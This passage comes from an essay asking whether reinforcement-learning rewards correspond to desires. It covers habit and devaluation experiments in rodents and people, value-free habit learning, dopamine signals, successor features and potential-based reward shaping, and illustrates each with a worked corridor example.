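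*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (Manusky, Green and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in mice. The researchers trained 27 mice to press for chocolate or vanilla drink, ending with two days on an interval schedule for some mice and seven for others. Before each test, a mouse drank its fill of either the flavor it had worked for or the other one. The briefly trained mice pressed less after filling up on the flavor they had worked for, while the overtrained mice pressed about equally after either flavor. When the researchers suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum of overtrained mice, those mice again pressed less after filling up on the flavor they had worked for.

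Daw and colleagues' account needs something in the brain to compare the two uncertainties, and the evidence for such an arbiter is thin. Okitsu and Sakai (2026), in *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, do without one. Their simulated animal always plans a few steps ahead and uses a cached value for everything beyond that:

Q(s₀, a₀) = max over later actions of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^D r_D + γ^(D+1) V(s_(D+1)) ]

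The more training sessions the simulated animals had, from 1 to 40, the less they adjusted to devaluation. Okitsu and Sakai's explanation is that the animals learn which events follow which quite quickly but need many sessions to learn the long-run value V, so V contributes more as training goes on. In the corridor, an agent of this kind that looks only one step ahead (D = 0) would still set off for the door, because it would value that step at 0.9. Once at the door, it would foresee a reward of 0 for the last step and not take it. This could explain why actions close to the food stay sensitive to devaluation longest. It also means that one agent can be goal-directed about its next step and habitual about the rest.

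### What an overtrained rat wants

Daw and colleagues describe the planner and the cache as "pursuing identical rational ends". On this reading, the overtrained rat's habit is a sensible shortcut that is out of date, and the urge to press is a derived desire whose end, food, the rat no longer wants. The cached value exists only because pressing earned food, and it will fade if the rat presses often enough without reward.

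But a derived desire requires a belief that pressing leads to food, and the cached value doesn't contain that belief, even if the rat has it. Daw and colleagues cite experiments in which disabling another part of the prefrontal cortex, the infralimbic cortex, made overtrained rats sensitive to devaluation again. Evidently the rats still knew what the lever produced after overtraining, but that knowledge had stopped guiding their pressing. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example of a driver who turns onto the usual road despite knowing that construction has blocked it. Few people would say that the driver wants to go down that road as a means to getting home.

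Another possibility is that pressing has become a final desire, something the rat now does for its own sake. In a second test by Manusky and colleagues, drink arrived every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed the lever, which restarted the clock. Overtrained mice pressed more than briefly trained ones and got less to drink. They may have been giving up drink in order to press, but an outdated value for pressing would have the same effect until they corrected it. A better test would be whether an overtrained animal learns something new just to get access to the lever, and keeps doing it when no food ever follows. Researchers have run tests like this for cues that predict food, but the habit experiments described so far didn't include one for pressing.

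It is also possible that the rat has no desire to press at all. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, argue that habits are "value-free". On their account, both cached values and planning belong to the goal-directed system, because both choose actions by expected reward. A habit is a separate tendency to repeat whatever the animal has often done in the same situation, regardless of how it turned out. Zhang and colleagues give the rule for its strength H:

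H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[ A − H(s, a) ]

Here A is 1 if the animal took the action and 0 if it did something else. If α is 0.5 and the corridor agent steps forward from the start on three runs, the habit's strength rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875. The rule contains no reward, so the strength would rise by the same amounts in a corridor that never had any food. If the food then spoils and the agent keeps walking, two more runs raise the strength to 0.94 and 0.97, whereas a cached value would eventually fall. On this account, the habit weakens only when the agent does something else.

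Miller and colleagues argue that habits usually repeat useful actions because the habit system learns from everything the animal does, including what it does under goal-directed control. On this account, food starts a habit by leading the animal to repeat an action, but the repetition alone sustains it. In their simulation, one action earns a reward half the time and another never does, until the rewards swap after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon learns that the second action is better, but the habit keeps favoring the first until the simulated animal has chosen the second consistently for some time.

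*Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, a review in Perspectives on Psychological Science, takes a similar position about people. According to the review, a familiar setting brings the habitual response directly to mind, and tests for hidden goals behind habits have not found any.

### A teaching signal without reward

If habits form through repetition alone, the brain needs a signal that registers what an animal has just done, whether or not the action was rewarded. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, report such a signal in mice. The mice heard a burst of tones and had to go to a port on one side if most of the tones were low and on the other side if most were high. The researchers measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rear part, as the mice moved.

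The researchers were looking for an action prediction error, the gap between the action a mouse takes and how strongly it was predicted in that situation. If a mouse goes left 90% of the time after a particular sound, the error when it does so is only 0.1. The dopamine signal behaved like this error. It shrank as the mice learned the task and grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. It did not respond significantly when a reward was larger or smaller than usual, although dopamine in another part of the striatum did.

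Triggering dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as a mouse made its choice also made the mouse more likely, over the session, to make the same choice after similar sounds. Triggering it when the outcome arrived had no such effect. The mice did not come to prefer a place where they received the stimulation, which counts against the idea that this dopamine signal makes the mice want the action or its surroundings.

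A simulated learner with only this signal never mastered the task because it kept repeating its own random choices. When Greenstreet and colleagues added a conventional reward signal, the learner did better than it did with the reward signal alone, because repetition strengthened choices that reward had already made common. The mice seemed to go through similar stages. Switching off cells in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, but the effect grew steadily once the mice chose correctly more than about 65% of the time.

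This is good evidence that brains have a mechanism for learning from repetition. It is weaker evidence about Adams's rats, because the mice were sorting sounds, not pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. Greenstreet and colleagues link their signal to devaluation through models of habit and through similar movement-related dopamine signals in the dorsolateral striatum.

The finding is a problem for Schroeder's reward theory, because the signal in the tail of the striatum is a dopamine signal that drives learning. If it counted as a reward signal, the theory would imply that mice want to do whatever they least expect to do. A defender can say that only learning about reward counts, but then needs a way to tell which dopamine signals are about reward. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) makes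 this harder by showing that dopamine in rats also tracks errors in predicting cues that have no value to the animal.

Devaluation tests can't settle whether habits come from cached values or from repetition, because models of both kinds reproduce the results. Zhang and colleagues simulated animals in which a habit gives an action a head start and goals then shift the decision until one action reaches a threshold. Devaluation sharply reduced lever pressing after 40 training trials, but after 240 the head start was large enough that the simulated animals pressed almost as often as before. The model has no cached reward values for habits and no arbiter between habits and goals.

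To separate the two explanations, researchers have to vary how often someone does something independently of how much reward it brings. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) did this with people in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, and in a second task had them make choices on instruction for no reward. The more often people had made a choice in training, the stronger the habit was in later tests. But the researchers also gave the same people several older tests of habit, including devaluation tests, and found no sign that the different tests measured the same thing. Repetition clearly has an effect of its own in people, but it is less certain that repetition is also what makes an overtrained rat insensitive to devaluation.

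### Whether the food had really lost its appeal

All these interpretations assume that devaluation worked, but experiments with people show how easily it can fail. Tricomi and colleagues trained people for one day or three to press keys for two snacks, then had them eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. The three-day group kept pressing for that snack, while the one-day group cut back. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported that longer training had failed to produce habits in a series of experiments, two of which used a very similar task. Two later teams could not reproduce the effect either. Both found that most of their participants had not adjusted to devaluation even after only one day of training, and concluded that the task creates habits almost immediately.

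Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suggest that many of these people still wanted the snack. Someone who is full doesn't have to eat their winnings on the spot, and may be happy to take them home. The researchers therefore replaced snacks with money and devalued one outcome by making it cost money. They trained 107 students for one day or three. The length of training made no difference, and most students behaved in a goal-directed way. The devaluation tended to have worked least well on the students who seemed habitual, and the researchers found the same relationship when they reanalyzed data from the two later teams.

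Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025), in *Motivational control of habits*, found that strong devaluation also removes responses to reward cues that seem automatic. In their game, a shape associated with a currency made people press more for that currency, but this effect disappeared once the currency became worthless. They also describe an earlier experiment in which a foul-tasting additive in lemonade stopped a lemonade cue from prompting people to work for it, but only if they had to drink the lemonade right afterward. People in these experiments had not practiced responding to the cues, so the results provide little evidence about overtraining. However, they show that weak devaluation can make behavior look habitual when the person still wants the outcome.

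The animal experiments are less vulnerable to this objection. Adams and Dickinson's rats refused even free pellets, so they were unlikely to be saving them for later. The mice in Manusky and colleagues' study had only eaten their fill, which is a weaker treatment, but it did change the behavior of the briefly trained mice. The failures with people may also reflect an ability to override habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point to experiments in which people responded habitually when they had to answer very quickly, but according to their goals when they had more time.

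### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

In Adams's experiment, rats kept working for food they no longer wanted. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge found something close to the reverse in 2013. They taught rats that when one lever appeared, they would get a squirt of sugar water in the mouth, and that when another appeared, they would get a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever and kept away from the salt lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats severely salt-deficient, which they had never been before. The next time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it as eagerly as the sugar lever. They had not yet tasted salt in this new state, so they could not have learned that it would now be pleasant.

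A cached value can't explain this. Under Juechems and Summerfield's setpoint rule, a rat with the right amount of salt that receives one more unit ends up 1 unit away from its setpoint, for a reward of −1. A rat that is 3 units short ends up only 2 units short, for a reward of +1. All the rats' training took place when they had the right amount of salt, so a cached value for the lever would be negative and stay negative until they tasted salt again. A planner would value the lever correctly if it predicted the salt and then calculated the reward from the body's current state.

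But the rats' behavior doesn't fit deliberate planning very well, because nibbling the lever did nothing to produce salt. Berridge distinguishes this kind of "wanting", a pull toward a cue, from a considered desire for an outcome. Lever pressing for food can also be slower to change than this pull. Daw and colleagues note that some actions become sensitive to devaluation only after the animal has tried the food in its new condition, whereas the salt-deprived rats needed no such experience.

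The experiment favors theories that place final ends in something more permanent than a liking for particular foods. If the final desire belongs to the mechanisms that regulate blood salt, as Schroeder holds, the drugs didn't change it, only how far the rats were from satisfying it. Pober's theory can also describe the case, but only if expected reward can change without any new experience of the reward. A learner that behaves like these rats has to store what follows the lever separately from how good it is, so that a change in the body can alter the value without altering the prediction.

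## Agents that store predictions apart from reward weights

*Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) describes a learner that stores predictions and rewards separately, as the salt-deprived rats seemed to do. It represents each state by the states likely to follow it. Dayan wanted what an agent learns about one state to carry over to others with similar successors. The design also gives an agent something like beliefs and something like desires, which makes it a promising case for the reward–desire mapping.

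### Predictions times weights

Dayan's successor representation is a table, M. For every pair of states, it holds the discounted number of times the agent can expect to arrive at the second after being in the first:

M_π(s, s̃) = E_π[ Σ γ^t · 1(s_(t+1) = s̃) | s₀ = s ]

The term 1(…) equals 1 if the agent arrives at s̃ on that step and 0 otherwise. For an agent that always steps forward in the corridor, the start's row contains 1 for the door and 0.9 for the food. Multiplying each entry by the reward for arriving there and adding the products gives the start's value, 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

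Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea from states to features. A list of numbers φ describes each step, a list of weights w gives the reward per unit of each feature, and the reward is their dot product, φ · w (multiply matching entries and add). Putting this into the definition of Q gives

Q_π(s, a) = E_π[ φ₀ · w + γφ₁ · w + γ²φ₂ · w + … ]

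= E_π[ φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + … ] · w

= ψ_π(s, a) · w

The weights are the same at every step, so they can be factored out of the expectation. The remaining factor, ψ, contains the expected discounted total of each feature, and Barreto and colleagues call its entries successor features. If there is one feature per state, marking arrival there, ψ reduces to Dayan's table.

Let the corridor have two features, arriving at the door and arriving at the food, with weights of 0 and 1. If the agent steps forward after each listed action, the predictions are:

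| Place | Action | ψ for door | ψ for food | Q = ψ · w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Forward | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Start | Stay | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Door | Forward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Door | Back | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The earlier agent that got an extra 0.1 for reaching the door has the same ψ, but its weights are (0.1, 1) instead of (0, 1), so anyone who could read the weights could tell the two agents apart.

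An agent can learn ψ by temporal differences, using the next action a′:

ψ(s, a) ← ψ(s, a) + α[ φ + γψ(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a) ]

With a step size of 0.5, the agent's prediction of food from the start is 0, 0.225 and 0.45 after the first, second and third runs, the same numbers as for the value learner. The predictions would grow just as fast if the food were worth nothing. This resembles latent learning, in which animals that have explored a maze without reward later find food there more quickly. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* uses such predictions to explain why the benefit depends on how the animal moved while exploring.

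The weights have a simpler rule, since the agent only has to fit the reward it gets on each step:

w ← w + α[ r − φ · w ]φ

Barreto and colleagues point out that each feature serves as a reward in the rule for ψ. The corridor agent therefore has, in effect, a value function for door arrivals, even though it gets no reward for reaching the door. So learning the discounted sum of a quantity can't be enough to make that quantity a final end. Reward differs from the other quantities here because the reward weights determine how much each prediction counts in a choice.

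### When the food spoils and when it moves

If the food spoils and its weight drops to 0, every Q in the table becomes 0 at once, without another walk down the corridor. The agent with the door bonus then has weights (0.1, 0). At the door, it compares 0 for going forward with 0.09 for going back, and turns around. If these agents have to learn the new weight by tasting the food, it may take several meals, but each change in the weight immediately updates Q at every place. A bodily state such as hunger or salt depletion might change the weight without any tasting.

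Suppose the food is as good as before, but someone has moved it to a cupboard near the start. The agent begins several runs at the door and finds the end of the corridor empty. Its prediction of food from the door falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Its prediction from the start stays at 0.9, because the agent updates it only when leaving the start. When the agent is put back at the start, it still heads for the door. A planner would have recorded that the last step no longer leads to food and used this in every later calculation.

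These results fit the reading of ψ as belief and w as desire. The agent acts like a person who no longer wants the food after it spoils, but who still wants it after it moves and is mistaken about where it is. Barreto and colleagues suggest that w could represent an animal's "taste" at a given moment, since thirst and hunger change how desirable water and food are. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) likewise treats the weights as preferences for features.

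Unlike the cached-value learner, the agent also stores a link between stepping toward the door and getting food. When it chooses, it computes its preference for the door from an end and a prediction about what the action will bring, much as a person derives a wish for the means. However, *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes the successor representation as a compilation of the environment's transitions that discards the individual steps, so the agent predicts that food will follow but doesn't store the steps that lead to it.

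### Old ends inside the predictions

*Reward Bases* notes that an agent with a stored successor table can trivially recompute correct values after any change in reward. Those values are correct only for the policy the table describes, which the agent learned under its old rewards, and a different policy may be better under the new ones.

The problem appears when the start has a second exit, which leads to a hall. From the hall, the agent can go to a shelf with a crumb worth 0.5 or to an empty closet, and reaching either one ends the run. After training, the agent would go from the hall to the shelf, so its predictions for taking the hall exit are 0.9 for the shelf and 0 for the closet. Someone then puts a cake worth 5 in the closet and lets the agent find it on runs that begin in the hall. The closet's weight rises to 5, and the agent now goes to the closet whenever it is in the hall.

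Back at the start, the agent still values the hall exit at 0.9 × 0.5 + 0 × 5 = 0.45, so it chooses the corridor, worth 0.9, even though the hall is now worth 4.5. Researchers call this kind of change "policy revaluation". The agent has the right weight for the cake and knows how to reach it from the hall, but its prediction for the start leaves out the closet because nothing there used to be worth having.

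Someone who reads ψ as belief can answer that it is a belief about the agent's own conduct, such as "If I go into the hall, I will end up at the shelf." People have beliefs like that, and this one was true until the cake arrived. But the answer seems right to me only as a description of what ψ contains, and it gives up something the mapping needs.

 The belief-like part can become false merely because the agent's desires have changed, so the two parts aren't independent.

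Barreto and colleagues reduce the problem by letting the agent keep several old policies, each with its own successor features. Faced with new weights, it takes the action that looks best under any of them:

π(s) = arg max over a of [ max over i of ψ_i(s, a) · w_new ]

They call this generalized policy improvement and prove that, with exact predictions, the resulting policy does at least as well under the new weights as every stored policy. If the agent had once trained when the closet held something rewarding, the stored prediction for the closet under that old policy would be 0.9, and the hall exit would correctly be valued at 4.5. The shortfall from the best possible policy is at most the product of 2/(1 − γ), the largest size of φ, and the distance between the new weights and the nearest old ones. With γ at 0.9, the first factor is 20, so the guarantee is loose unless the agent has trained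 with similar weights.

Barreto and colleagues tested successor features with a simulated agent that collected objects in four rooms over 250 tasks. The objects' rewards changed every 20,000 steps. The agent earned more than twice the average return of a method that reused old policies without successor features.

People seem to reuse policies too. In a 2021 study by Momchil Tomov and colleagues, which Carvalho and colleagues review, participants practiced a two-step task under some sets of reward weights, then were told a new set and got a single trial under it. They tended to follow whichever practiced policy did best under the new weights, even when an unpracticed one would have done better.

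### Changed rewards and changed routes in people

Ordinary devaluation can't distinguish a planner from a successor learner, because both adjust when an outcome loses its worth. In 2017 Ida Momennejad and colleagues therefore compared changes in reward with changes in transitions. Their participants learned two sequences of states and then relearned only the second half of each. Carvalho and colleagues give the design:

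| | Training | After reward change | After transition change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sequence | 1 → 3 → 5, $10 | 3 → 5, $1 | 3 → 6, $1 |
| Second sequence | 2 → 4 → 6, $1 | 4 → 6, $10 | 4 → 5, $10 |

Participants then chose between states 1 and 2, which they had not seen during relearning. State 2 was the better choice after either change. A planner would pick it both times, and a learner with cached values would pick state 1 both times. A successor learner would pick state 2 after the reward change but state 1 after the transition change, because it would still predict that state 1 leads to state 5 and its $10.

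People adjusted to both changes, but significantly better to the reward change. They may combine planning with a successor representation, or they may only plan but learn rewards faster than transitions. To separate these explanations, Momennejad and colleagues ran a version in which participants chose their own routes, and included policy revaluation, where a new reward appears in a neglected state. A planner that learns rewards quickly should handle this easily, but people did about as badly as after a transition change, which favors the combination. Carvalho and colleagues describe another explanation for the partial success after transition changes, in which a learner tracks how its predictions vary together and so corrects its prediction for state 1 when it learns about state 3.

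*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with a different result. It tested 520 people online, half of them high-risk drinkers. Participants looked for cash in a virtual apartment or drinks in a virtual bar, along four routes through ten states. They had 24 learning trials, nine relearning trials that began partway along the routes, and five test trials that began at the start.

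The 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment task switched routes after a transition change no more often than they did by mistake in a control condition. But after policy revaluation, they did about as well as after an ordinary reward change. An agent whose predictions reflect its old ends should have failed the policy revaluation test, as the agent with the cake did.

Musial and colleagues think these participants probably used a successor representation for a random policy, which gives every route equal weight. The first four learning trials sent each participant down each route once, which may have helped them form it. In the corridor example, an agent with this representation would expect to pick the shelf or the closet with equal probability, and would value the hall exit at 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 5) = 2.475. This is well below the true value of 4.5, but high enough for the agent to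 choose the hall.

A planner that learns rewards faster than transitions could also produce this pattern, and the evidence against this explanation is modest. The best random-policy model without a cached-value component averaged 141 on a measure of fit where lower is better, compared with 148 for the planner, with standard errors of nearly 6. People also responded faster after transition changes than after reward changes, which would be surprising if they were planning each time.

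If Musial and colleagues are right, people's predictions can be fairly independent of their old goals, at least when they have had to try every option once. In the bar, both heavy and light drinkers adapted less well to changed rewards and seemed to rely more on cached values.

### Predictions in brains and in newer machines

According to Carvalho and colleagues, many firing patterns of place cells (hippocampal neurons that respond to an animal's location) are consistent with a successor representation. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* argues that choices that look like planning could come from the kind of learning usually associated with cached values, applied to a different representation.

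Dopamine may help to train such predictions. Dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of the same size, even though the amount of reward matches the prediction. Matthew Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2018 that dopamine carries a separate error for each feature, as the rule for ψ requires. In a later study, researchers could decode the identity of a reward from groups of dopamine neurons but not from single ones, and this information disappeared as the animals learned. If the proposal is correct, much of the dopamine signal trains something closer to belief, which adds to the problem that value-free dopamine signals pose for Schroeder's reward theory.

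Engineers have dealt with outdated policies by making the predictions depend on the weights. Carvalho and colleagues describe networks that take a task's weights as an input and predict the features that would follow if the agent acted on those weights. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) went further with forward–backward representations, which don't need a designer to choose the features. As *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) explains, one network, F, takes a state, an action and a task vector z, and another, B, takes a possible future state. Training makes their product match the discounted visits to that state:

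F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ≈ M_(π_z)(s, a, s′) / ρ(s′)

Here π_z is the policy for task z, and ρ(s′) is how common state s′ is in a reference distribution. Given a new reward function, the agent averages reward × B over that distribution to get z, and F · z then approximates Q. The predictions are no longer tied to one old set of ends, but computing them still requires specifying some ends. They resemble a person's beliefs about what would happen if that person wanted one thing or another.

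### One agent, many splits

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) points out that even perfect forward–backward representations are not unique, because applying the same rotation to both factors leaves their product unchanged. Successor features have the same freedom, and more of it. Take any invertible matrix A, replace the features φ with Aφ, and replace the weights w with A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse. Every reward stays the same:

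(Aφ) · (A⁻ᵀw) = φᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀw = φ · w

Since ψ is a discounted sum of features, it becomes Aψ, and every Q stays the same too.

In the corridor, let A have rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The first feature is still arriving at the door. The second is now arriving at either the door or the food, which we can call progress. The weights change from (0, 1) to (−1, 1):

| Choice | ψ for door and food | ψ for door and progress | Q either way |
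|---|---|---|---|
| Start, forward | 1, 0.9 | 1, 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Start, stay | 0.9, 0.81 | 0.9, 1.71 | 0.81 |
| Door, forward | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Door, back | 0.9, 0.81 | 0.9, 1.71 | 0.81 |

If reward weights are desires, the first agent wants food and doesn't care about the door, while the second wants progress and dislikes the door as much as it wants progress. Yet the two agents get the same reward on every step and make the same choices.

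A change of features can even move everything specific to what the agent wants into ψ, the part that was supposed to be belief. If the first row of A is w, the first new feature is the reward, its weight is 1 and every other weight is 0. The first entry of ψ is then Q. To show that their setup can represent any reward function, Barreto and colleagues mention that reward could be used as a feature.

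They also note that a weight can represent how available a feature is as well as how desirable it is. An agent with one feature per place, including the cupboard, would treat the moved food as a change in weights, with the end of the corridor now worth 0 and the cupboard worth 1. For the agent with a feature for food, the same event made a prediction false. Whether the event changes the agent's predictions about the world or its goals therefore depends on its list of features.

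*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) finds that the same features are optimal for three different classes of task, and *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks* (2019) favors features that separate the factors at work in an environment. But if A is an invertible matrix, φ and Aφ can represent exactly the same reward functions and give the same values for each, so we can't choose between them by how well an agent could do with its features.

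How the agent learns is more informative. Suppose both corridor agents eat one spoiled meal, expecting a reward of 1 and getting 0, and update their weights with a step size of 0.5. The first agent's weights become (0, 0.5). At the start, it still steps forward, because that is worth 0.45 and staying is worth 0.405. The second agent's weights become (−1, 0.5), so arriving at the door now counts as −0.5. It stays where it is, because staying is worth −0.045 and stepping forward is worth −0.05. The bad meal made the second agent value the door less as well as the food, so the two splits were different even while the agents behaved the same way.

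This test can't separate features that differ only by a rotation, because the rule for learning weights then changes both agents' rewards in the same way. In those cases, it helps to look at which weights change on their own. When the rats lost salt, the salt lever became attractive and the sugar lever remained attractive. Describing this takes one change if salt and sugar have separate weights, but several coordinated changes if the features mix the two. That is a reason to treat salt and sugar as separate objects of the rats' desires. A machine that receives its weights from an engineer has no needs that shift in this way, and the division between its beliefs and desires may reflect only how the engineer chose to describe the task.

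## Shaping rewards that leave behavior unchanged

Describing the same food as "food" or as "progress" changed an agent's features and weights but not its reward on any step. Potential-based shaping changes the reward on almost every step, but the best way to behave stays the same.

Engineers use reward shaping to speed up learning. An agent that gets a reward only at its goal may wander for a long time before first reaching it, so designers add smaller rewards for progress. Badly chosen ones can lead the agent away from the goal, but *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identified a form of extra reward that never does.

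The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually a guess at how promising the state is. Every step then pays the ordinary reward plus the discounted change in potential:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The reward can now depend on the state s′ that an action leads to, as well as on the action. Ng and colleagues proved that R′ and R have the same optimal policies, whatever the transition rule. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

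### Why the extra reward cancels

To see why this works, add up the discounted shaping rewards over a run of n steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(s_n) − Φ(s_(n−1))] = γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so only the two ends remain. If the run goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, γⁿ shrinks the last term to 0. If the run ends, the designer has to give the final state a potential of 0. Otherwise, as Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain, the agent keeps some of the extra reward, which can change the optimal policy. With that condition met,

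G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't choose where a run starts, so shaping lowers the expected return of every policy by the same amount and preserves the whole ranking of policies. Starting the sum at a later state s gives V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) for any policy.

The earlier bonus of 0.1 for stepping from the start to the door does not have this form, because the agent can step back without penalty and collect it again. The bonus is harmless in the original corridor, but if the food were worth only 0.4, the agent would get more reward by going back and forth forever than by eating. To make the bonus safe, a designer could set Φ(door) to 0.111 and the other potentials to 0. Stepping to the door would still add 0.1, but leaving it, even to eat, would subtract 0.111. Discounted by one step, that penalty is 0.1, which cancels the bonus.

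Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary, in a limited sense. As the study notes *Inverse RL* explain, for any extra reward without this form, there is some transition rule and some ordinary reward for which no policy that is optimal with the extra reward is optimal without it. Other additions may still be harmless in a particular environment, as the door bonus shows. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) strengthens the result. Even if a designer knows that some transitions are impossible, only additions of this form are safe, provided that, as far as the designer knows, the agent might be able to control which of the possible next states it reaches.

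### Turning value into reward

Nothing prevents a designer from using the optimal values themselves as potentials. In the corridor, that means setting Φ to 0.9 at the start, 1 at the door and 0 at the food:

| Place | Action | Original reward | Shaping reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Forward | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| Start | Stay | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09 | −0.09 |
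| Door | Forward | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Door | Back | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 | −0.19 |

If the agent could also wait at the door, waiting would give a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. Since V′ = V* − Φ, every optimal value is 0, and the agent can find the best action by comparing immediate rewards alone.

The total rewards equal the original agent's "advantages". An action's advantage is the amount by which it falls short of the best action available, Q*(s, a) − V*(s). For staying at the start, that is 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09. The match is general, because the expected shaped reward is

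E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′) ] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

The original agent had to work out from later rewards how bad it was to stay, while the shaped agent gets the result of that calculation as a reward.

This is awkward for the reward–desire mapping. Under that mapping, the shaped agent would have no derived desires, because it expects no further reward from any place as long as it acts well. Its only intrinsic desires would be to avoid waiting and turning back. Yet it goes straight to the food, even though it gets no reward for eating.

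Even the agent's aversions depend on an arbitrary constant. Müller and Kudenko improve learning in some tasks by shifting every potential except the final state's by the same amount. Subtracting 1 makes the potential −0.1 at the start and 0 at the door. Stepping to the door then gives a reward of 0.1, staying at the start gives 0.01, eating gives 1 and turning back gives −0.09. The best route is unchanged, but the agent now seems to like both the door and the food, and even waiting is mildly rewarding.

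Designers rarely know V*, which is what the agent is trying to learn, so they approximate it. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes one of Ng and colleagues' test cases, a grid where every step gives a reward of -1 and each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of steps still needed.

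### A reward or a first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that even a complete record of an agent's learning is not always enough to tell shaping rewards from ordinary ones.

He compares two agents that use Q-learning, a version of temporal-difference learning that stores a value for each action in each state. The shaped learner starts with values Q₀(s, a) and gets shaping rewards. The other agent, which we can call the optimist, starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and gets only the ordinary reward. Let Δ(s, a) be the total change that learning has made to a stored value so far. Suppose the two agents have had the same experiences and their changes have been equal up to now, as they are at the beginning when both are 0. On the next step, the shaped learner's error is

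r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max over a′ of [ Q₀(s′, a′) + Δ(s′, a′) ] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a)

and the optimist's error is

r + γ max over a′ of [ Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + Δ(s′, a′) ] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s, a)

The potential Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so it can move outside the maximum. The two errors are then identical, so both agents change their stored values by the same amount, and the same argument applies on the next step.

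Their choices match too. In any state, the optimist's value for each action exceeds the shaped learner's by the same amount, Φ(s), so the gaps between the actions' values are the same for both. Most common ways of choosing depend only on those gaps, including always taking the best action, taking the best action but occasionally a random one, and choosing each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ).

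In the corridor, suppose the shaped learner's values all begin at zero, while the optimist's begin at 0.9 for both actions at the start and 1 for both at the door. If each learner stays at the start once, each has an error of −0.09. With a step size of 0.5, the shaped learner's value for staying falls from 0 to −0.045, and the optimist's falls from 0.9 to 0.855. Both now prefer going forward by 0.045. The drop came from a penalty for the shaped learner and from an overly high initial estimate for the optimist.

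So the same number can be a reward in one agent and an initial expectation in another, with the same sequence of learning signals in both. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to identify final desires by what triggers those signals, as Schroeder's reward theory might suggest. Pober's theory does distinguish the agents, since the optimist begins by expecting 0.9 at the start and the shaped learner begins by expecting nothing.

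The equivalence would fail for an agent that quit whenever its stored value fell below 0.5, because only the shaped learner would quit immediately. The equivalence also requires the potential to stay fixed. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that in many current systems the information behind the extra rewards changes during training. Müller and Kudenko report that a changing potential can still preserve the optimal policy, but that changing the initial values can no longer reproduce its effect on learning.

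Shaping can still affect learning under Wiewiora's result, because the result equates a shaped agent with an unshaped one that has different initial values, and initial values matter a great deal. Müller and Kudenko trained agents on a 25-by-25 grid with V* as the potential. Agents whose stored values all began at 1 or −1 had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps, while those that began at 0 learned quickly but took longer to become reliable. By Wiewiora's theorem, a shaped agent that begins at 1 is equivalent to an unshaped one that overestimates the value of every place by 1, and it has to try many bad actions before its values fall. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) adds that an agent may still enter dangerous states while it learns, even if the optimal policy avoids them.

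### How much reward an observer can recover

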